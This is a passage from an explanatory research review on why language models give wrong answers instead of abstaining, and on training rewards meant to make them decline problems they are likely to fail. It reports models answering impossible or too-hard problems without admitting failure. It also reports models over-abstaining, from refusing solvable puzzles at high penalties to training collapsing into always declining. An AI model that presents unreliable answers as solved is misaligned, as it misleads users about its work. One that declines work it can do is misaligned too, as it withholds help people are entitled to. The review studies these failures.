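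Yang and Wang varied how many valid quantities they requested to test whether models failed to reject impossible beams because a status of "cannot solve" would also discard the three valid answers. Claude Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when there were no valid answers to lose and 18 of 20 when there were three, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Giving each quantity its own status helped on the original beams but not consistently on new designs.

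Scoring had a clearer effect on the disks. In one prompt, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost nine and "cannot solve" scored zero, so answering was worthwhile only above 90% confidence. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of five, and Claude Opus 5 all 18 instead of nine, without rejecting any possible ones. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of the 20 possible beams under the same prompt. The prompt also draws attention to the option of declining, so the points may not be the only cause.

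A Python tool made no detectable difference for the two models that received it. Claude Opus 5 accepted an impossible design in 28 cases with the tool, and in 22 of them its code had printed a limit below the requested value. Code helped substantially in the markets, but it was used differently there. GPT-5.2's programs often contained an explicit test for a solution and returned nothing when the search failed. In the mechanical problems, the code calculated the limit, and the model still had to decide how to respond to it.

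These results come from two problem families, with few designs in each condition, and no human checked the classification of the replies. But the central comparison doesn't depend on that classification, because a deterministic program graded whether each model accepted or rejected the design.

### Weighing the three explanations

The least convincing explanation is that a single weakness causes both failures. Code execution nearly eliminated GPT-5.2's errors on markets with 30 agents on each side but did not reduce its errors in comparing bundles. Claude Opus 5 could calculate a limit and judge feasibility but still accepted impossible designs. Gemini 3 was good at both solving puzzles and detecting unsolvable ones. That result is compatible with a shared cause, but equally with the possibility that failed execution spoils the check for whether a puzzle can be solved.

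Failed execution best explains why models misjudge solvability when establishing it takes a long calculation. GPT-5.2 could tell solvable from unsolvable markets with 10 agents on each side, but not with 30 unless it used code. The Countdown model that overlooked a repeated 6 is a small-scale example of the same failure. Failed execution can't account for the beam results, because the models had the skill, or for the bundle results, because correct calculation could not supply the missing preference.

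A habit of answering explains more of those cases. GPT-5.2 never claimed that a market was unsolvable unless the prompt mentioned the possibility, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far more impossible disks under a different scoring rule. But the same model can show this habit on one task and not on another. The open model gpt-oss-120b didn't decline Countdown puzzles even when invited to. Yet when it looked for super-stable matchings and could return an empty answer, it gave no valid matching for 80% to 100% of the solvable markets. One possible reason is that "no solution exists" looks like an ordinary answer to a mathematical question, while "I can't solve this" admits failure. If so, models may call a problem unsolvable when they should say it is too hard for them.

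Training experiments by Peng and colleagues also give mixed evidence on whether skill and abstention are independent. When they trained Llama3-8B only on solvable problems, its accuracy on such problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, but its detection of unsolvable ones fell from 34.6% to 4.1%, which is consistent with a habit of answering. The same kind of training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 43.4% to 57.7% and its detection from 38.8% to 62.6%, as we would expect if better execution also improved its check for solvability. Peng and colleagues conclude that models need unsolvable examples to learn detection, but Qwen3-4B's detection improved considerably without any.

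A model can therefore fail to abstain both because execution errors spoil its check for a solution and because it tends to answer anyway. How much each contributes depends on the model and the task, and none of these studies measures this directly. Researchers could measure it by asking only whether a market has a solution, as Yang and Wang did with beams, and increasing the size of the market. If the model's judgement of feasibility failed at the same size as its full answers, execution errors would be the main cause. If its judgement stayed accurate at larger sizes, the model would be answering even though it could tell that it should not.

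## Training models to abstain when they are likely to fail

Training experiments can test more directly whether rewards make models answer when they should abstain. Researchers keep the model and problems the same and change only the score for an error or an abstention. If the model then declines problems it would have got wrong and still solves the others, its earlier guesses can't have been due only to a lack of ability.

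These experiments use reinforcement learning. A model writes several responses to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

### Rewarding only correct answers

The usual reward for training models on mathematics and puzzles gives a right answer a high score and everything else the same low score, so "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao report that this kind of training makes models less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

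Guan and colleagues found a similar effect on Countdown puzzles, which do have solutions. They trained two Qwen3 models on 3,000 puzzles with four, six or eight numbers, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table gives percentages, and the wrong-answer rates are calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Failures not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
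| Qwen3-8B | none | 59.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | standard | 64.1 | 35.6 | 0.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 63.3 | 28.9 | 7.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | standard | 56.4 | 41.4 | 2.2 | 95.0 |

The smaller model lost nearly all its abstentions. Its right answers rose by 4.4 percentage points and its wrong answers by 9.2, so roughly one in three of the former abstentions became a right answer. This change increases a reward that treats abstentions as errors. The larger model lost accuracy as well as abstentions, so its training simply went badly.

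Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt is easier than new training, but it may not make models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a right answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models almost never abstained on grade-school mathematics. None abstained on 1,273 medical exam questions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%.

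Stating a penalty in the prompt can make a model abstain more often, though it doesn't work on every task or for every model. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8% at the highest penalty, and a similar prompt made Claude Opus 5 reject every impossible disk in Yang and Wang's experiment. Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cannot override what training has rewarded is therefore too strong.

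### Four rewards and their thresholds

The four methods below change the reward. RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) comes from Damani and colleagues (2026), Reinforced Hesitation from Mohamadi and colleagues, and CaRL (Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning) from Guan and colleagues. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method, GracefulRL. In the table, $q$ is the confidence the model states with its answer.

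| Method | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | $1-(1-q)^2$ | – | $-q^2$ | a cut-off chosen after training |
| Reinforced Hesitation | 1 | 0 | $-\lambda$ | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ |
| CaRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| GracefulRL | 1 | $c$ | 0 | $c$ |

The last three rewards follow the rule already derived for test scores, but use different units. CaRL's reward is the same as Reinforced Hesitation's with $\lambda = 1$, and a GracefulRL reward of $c = 0.8$ for abstaining corresponds to $\lambda = 4$.

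### Rewarding honest confidence

RLCR has no separate reward for abstaining. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = 2pq - q^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its true chance $p$ of being right, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating $p$ accurately and making it as high as possible. A developer can then set a confidence cut-off for each use and treat answers below it as abstentions.

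Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method, Reinforced Hesitation, on 2,538 difficult competition problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B with RLCR and set its cut-off at the threshold for each penalty. With Reinforced Hesitation, they trained a separate copy for each penalty. The table shows percentages of all responses.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | RLCR: right | RLCR: wrong | Reinforced Hesitation: right | Reinforced Hesitation: wrong |
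|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 | 11.3 | 88.5 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 | 7.4 | 87.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 | 5.8 | 85.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 | 5.8 | 81.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 | 2.6 | 62.9 | 2.8 |

Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than RLCR at every penalty above zero, but the large gap in the last row is partly due to a small error in RLCR's confidence. Raising the cut-off from 83% to 91% made RLCR withhold 38.2 points of right answers and 3.2 points of wrong ones. About 92% of the withheld answers were right, which is above the cut-off, so RLCR should have given them, but its stated confidence fell just below 91%. The model also seems to have stated only a few different confidence values, because moving the cut-off from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing. Keeping the 83% cut-off at $\lambda = 10$ would have raised RLCR's score by about six points, or a third of the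 gap.

Models trained with Reinforced Hesitation followed their thresholds quite well at high penalties. The copy trained at $\lambda = 10$ gave about 19 percentage points fewer right answers than the copy trained at $\lambda = 5$, and about 2.5 points fewer wrong ones. Just under 90% of the answers it dropped were right. That is between the two thresholds of 83% and 91%, where the $\lambda = 5$ copy should answer and the $\lambda = 10$ copy should abstain. The same 2,538 problems were also used to choose which version of each model to keep, so the absolute scores may be slightly too high.

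Arora and colleagues also found RLCR weaker than their own method. In their 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked about halfway through training and then declined, while the Brier score kept improving. One possible reason is that RLCR gives little reward for early progress on hard problems. A calibrated model with a chance $p$ of success has an expected reward of $p^2$, so raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.1 under ordinary scoring. Both comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a rival method.

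### Charging for errors

The main experiment with Reinforced Hesitation used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements by five to seven people, such as "Henry is a knave", and has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. Every puzzle can be solved systematically by assuming one person's type and following the consequences until they contradict each other. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 of these puzzles, using six different penalties for wrong answers.

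With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the test puzzles right and almost never abstained. With $\lambda = 1$, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% were errors or badly formatted replies. Accuracy on the puzzles it answered rose above 99% at $\lambda = 10$. At $\lambda = 20$, the model abstained on every puzzle.

The run with $\lambda = 10$ nearly ended the same way. After about 80 training steps, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 it abstained on 10% of them, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the harder ones. The recovery shows that the model had not lost the ability to solve the easier puzzles.

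Training a separate copy for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on the competition mathematics problems with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty.

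### Turning failed attempts into refusals

A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains during training. CaRL addresses this by rewriting the model's failures:

1. When an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the system keeps the reasoning and removes the final answer.
2. It inserts a sentence saying that the model cannot solve the problem and will report how far it got.
3. The model writes a short summary of its attempt.
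4. The system adds this version to the training batch with a reward of 0, next to the original with its reward of −1.

The model thus trains on the same reasoning with two endings, and the refusal scores higher. Guan and colleagues compared CaRL with the new reward alone. The table gives percentages of Countdown puzzles, calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of failures the model did not admit.

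| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | new reward only | 62.7 | 36.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | CaRL | 61.0 | 2.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | new reward only | 68.2 | 7.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | CaRL | 67.3 | 0.3 | 32.4 |

CaRL removed about nine tenths of the smaller model's original errors without lowering its accuracy, by training it to abstain on most of the puzzles it could not solve. This is strong evidence that the errors did not come from limited ability alone.

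The new reward alone did not improve abstention in the smaller model, but it worked fairly well for the larger one. Guan and colleagues explain that models abstain too rarely for the reward to take effect. This doesn't fit their own figures well, because before training the smaller model (8 billion parameters) declined 13.9% of the puzzles and the larger one (14 billion) only 7.9%. The difference in results may be due to model size or to chance in a single training run. The reward alone did teach the even smaller model in the island experiment to abstain, but that model's prompt had told it to reply "I don't know" whenever it was not confident.

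When a model abstains after CaRL training, it also tends to report that it failed to find a solution rather than claim that none exists. Asked to make 151 from eight numbers, the trained model wrote that its closest attempt gave 89, that it couldn't solve the puzzle, and that further search without a systematic algorithm or a computer would be unproductive. A solution does exist, so calling the puzzle unsolvable would have been wrong.

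### Why training can collapse into always abstaining

Arora and colleagues show how a reward for abstaining can go wrong in mazes. A small neural network earned 1 for reaching a goal within 50 steps, $c$ for abstaining by taking a clear passage to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. The network could have reached the goal in every maze. Yet with $c = 0.4$, two standard training methods soon made it go to the safe square every time. The researchers varied $c$ with only one of these methods, and every value they tested from 0.3 up had the same result. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it soon stopped improving.

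At the start, the network reached the goal in about a fifth of its attempts, so taking the safe square gave a higher expected reward than trying to reach the goal. Always taking the safe square would be the right choice if the network could never improve, but a network that stops trying has no successes to learn from and therefore stays at its initial skill level.

The same thing can happen to a language model. Suppose that $c = 0.4$ and the model writes 32 responses to a problem, of which one is right, six are wrong and 25 say "I don't know". The average reward is 0.34. Standard training strengthens each response in proportion to its reward minus this average. The last column shows the same figures for GracefulRL, without the small constant that the method adds for stability.

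| Response | Number | Reward | Standard training | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +0.656 | +0.584 |
| "I don't know" | 25 | 0.4 | +0.056 | −0.016 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −0.344 | −0.031 |

Standard training makes abstaining more likely here, even though one response shows that the model can solve the problem. As the model abstains more, it gives right answers less often, and the total push towards them shrinks in proportion to their probability.

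GracefulRL replaces the expected reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of a right answer and $p_E$ that of a wrong one. The first logarithm falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, which makes giving up on a problem very costly. In training, this amounts to dividing a credit of $1-c$ among the right responses in the group and a credit of $c$ among all responses that are not wrong. A lone right answer receives the whole of the first credit, so it carries far more weight than any single abstention. If none of the 32 responses is right, only the second credit remains, and the method favours abstaining over errors.

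The standard and logarithmic objectives differ most near a collapse. For example, a model might choose directly among the three outcomes, with probabilities of 0.001 for a right answer, 0.001 for a wrong answer and 0.998 for abstaining. With $c = 0.4$, the standard objective pushes this model towards the right answer with a strength of about 0.0006, compared with about 0.6 for the logarithmic objective.

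This guarantee applies to the average over all possible responses, but training samples only a limited number. If each response has a 0.001 probability of being right, a group of 32 will contain no right answer about 97% of the time. GracefulRL can therefore still collapse. In the maze with $c = 0.8$, it collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64.

The logarithm also changes the best policy. Suppose a model has a fixed chance $q$ of solving a problem whenever it answers. To maximise the expected reward, it should always answer if $q > c$ and never answer if $q < c$. Under GracefulRL's logarithmic objective, it should still always answer if $q > c$, but if $q < c$ it should answer with probability $(1-c)/(1-q)$. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, for example, it should answer half the time.

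### What GracefulRL achieved

Arora and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained each model on all five values of $c$ at once, using a different prompt sentence for each value, from "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." This worked much better than stating the penalty in the prompt did in Reinforced Hesitation, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. With standard training at $c = 0.4$, the smaller model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

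On AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the most cautious prompt cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model always answered under the most optimistic prompt, its success rate fell from about 21% to about 18%, and it abstained on about 73% of the problems under the cautious one. About two thirds of the answers it still gave were right, compared with a fifth under the optimistic prompt.

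That is an impressive improvement, but it falls short of the target. The cautious prompt corresponds to $c = 0.8$, so the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Under the original reward, the cautious model scores about 0.76 on AIME, while a model that always abstained would score 0.80. One reason may be that the logarithmic objective tolerates attempts below the threshold. Many users would still prefer the trained model, because it solves some problems.

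In Minesweeper, training a model to abstain also raised its success rate, though not at every value of $c$. The player reveals squares one by one and loses on hitting a mine. Surviving to the last turn without clearing the board counted as abstaining. With $c = 0.5$, a 4-billion-parameter model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine or made an invalid move in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained only to win. With $c = 0.25$, however, the success rate was 66.0%. Avoiding errors can help a model win because an error ends the game. The researchers chose boards that a player can clear by deduction, so hitting a mine means that the model reasoned wrongly or took an unnecessary risk. The model trained only to win made most of its errors late in the game, when it had little to lose by gambling.

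### Results on other tasks

A model could learn to refuse Countdown puzzles of a certain kind without learning anything about its own competence. Guan and colleagues therefore tested their trained models on Sudoku, which was not in the training data and needs longer reasoning. They also tested a supervised baseline, which learned by imitating a fixed collection of correct solutions and appropriate refusals. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-8B. (The paper's column of refusal rates contradicts its other measures for Sudoku, so the last two columns here come from those measures, which agree with each other.)

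| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 47.5 | 5.6 |
| Supervised | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| CaRL | 46.3 | 23.1 | 30.6 |

The supervised model had declined only about a third of the Countdown puzzles, with few errors. On Sudoku it declined nearly everything and solved nothing, although the original model could solve almost half. It had evidently learned when to refuse Countdown puzzles rather than to recognize when it was likely to fail, and testing it only on Countdown, its training task, would not have revealed this.

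CaRL halved the errors and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Refusing the same number of additional questions at random would have lowered it by about 12 points. The larger model refused less selectively and lost 5.9 points.

In both tasks, unlike many others, a model can check a proposed solution. If the numbers don't add up to the target, or a row contains two sevens, the model can tell that the solution is wrong without estimating its chances of success. The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are therefore more informative. CaRL training reduced the share of right answers from 59.9% to 58.3%, and the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 40% to 23%.

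Arora and colleagues tested broader transfer on AbstentionBench, where most questions are unrelated to mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model's average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$. An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590.

The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. In the sample, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have an F1 of about 0.62. The comparison with the instruction-trained model is also uneven, because GracefulRL's abstentions counted only if they used an exact phrase, whereas another language model judged the instruction-trained model's responses.

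AbstentionBench also expects the model to answer any question that has an answer, even if it is too hard for the model. GracefulRL trains models to decline such questions, so the benchmark may penalise them for doing what they were trained to do. Peng and colleagues propose training on unsolvable puzzles, which teaches a model to recognise infeasible instances but not solvable ones beyond its capacity. Abstain-R1 (2026), which Mohamadi and colleagues describe as complementary to their method, also rewards the model for stating what information is missing from an underdetermined question.

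The language models in these experiments all have published weights and between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models may need less help, since the new reward alone worked for the 14-billion-parameter model and not for the 8-billion-parameter one, but two models are too few to establish a trend. As Mohamadi and colleagues point out, companies don't document the rewards they use for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower hallucination rates of some recent models come from rewards like these.

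### Recognising limits or signs of difficulty

A model that abstains on the right problems may have noticed that its own reasoning is failing, or it may be reacting to features that usually mark hard problems. In the island experiment, models with moderate or high penalties abstained on 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles and 5% to 15% of the easy ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned when an answer is worth the risk of a penalty. But they defined hard puzzles by features visible in the text, such as nested conditions and the phrase "if and only if", so a model could get the same result by counting such phrases. A better test would compare puzzles with similar wording that the model solves at very different rates.

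The models' stated reasons don't settle the matter either. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions and sorted them by the explanation in the reasoning. Of these explanations, 59% were about time or effort, such as "This is taking too long," 23% were about difficulty, 14% about a contradiction or dead end, and 5% about the number of cases left to check. However, the prompt included instructions to abstain if a puzzle seemed too complex or contradictory, or if the model couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, and most of the explanations repeat these conditions.

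Lack of time was also a real constraint. The penalty for exceeding the token limit was half the penalty for a wrong answer, and abstaining carried no penalty, so abstaining was sensible when a model was near the limit and far from a solution. In that case, "This is taking too long" accurately describes the current attempt, but it doesn't mean that the puzzle is beyond the model's capacity.

Results from repeated attempts support this reading. When the model trained with $\lambda = 1$ abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 times. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the new answers were right. The model could therefore solve most of the puzzles it had declined, and abstention was a sign that one attempt had gone badly. This makes it useful for a user to ask again after an "I don't know".

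High penalties led to some clear over-abstention. At $\lambda = 10$, the trained model abstained in 69% to 78% of its attempts at three puzzles that the unpenalised model solved 98% to 100% of the time. On one of these puzzles, it followed the same reasoning as a successful run, then stopped shortly before the solution. It always abstained on two other puzzles, which the unpenalised model solved 86% and 88% of the time. Abstaining on those two was correct if the trained model had the same chance of success, because at this penalty answering is only worthwhile when that chance is above 91%.

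Arora and colleagues reproduce a response that is the best sign that a model can react to its own errors. The problem describes an urn of red and blue marbles in which drawing four red ones is as likely as drawing five. With $r$ red and $b$ blue marbles, the correct condition is $5(b-2) = 3(r-4)$, but the model made an algebra mistake and got $(r-4)(b-2) = 5/3$. It noticed that a product of two whole numbers can't be a fraction, rechecked the calculation and got the same result. It then reasoned that it had probably made a mistake, since the problem says solutions exist, and replied "I don't know". The model abstained because a check had exposed a faulty step, and it would not have had this warning if the mistake had not produced a fraction.
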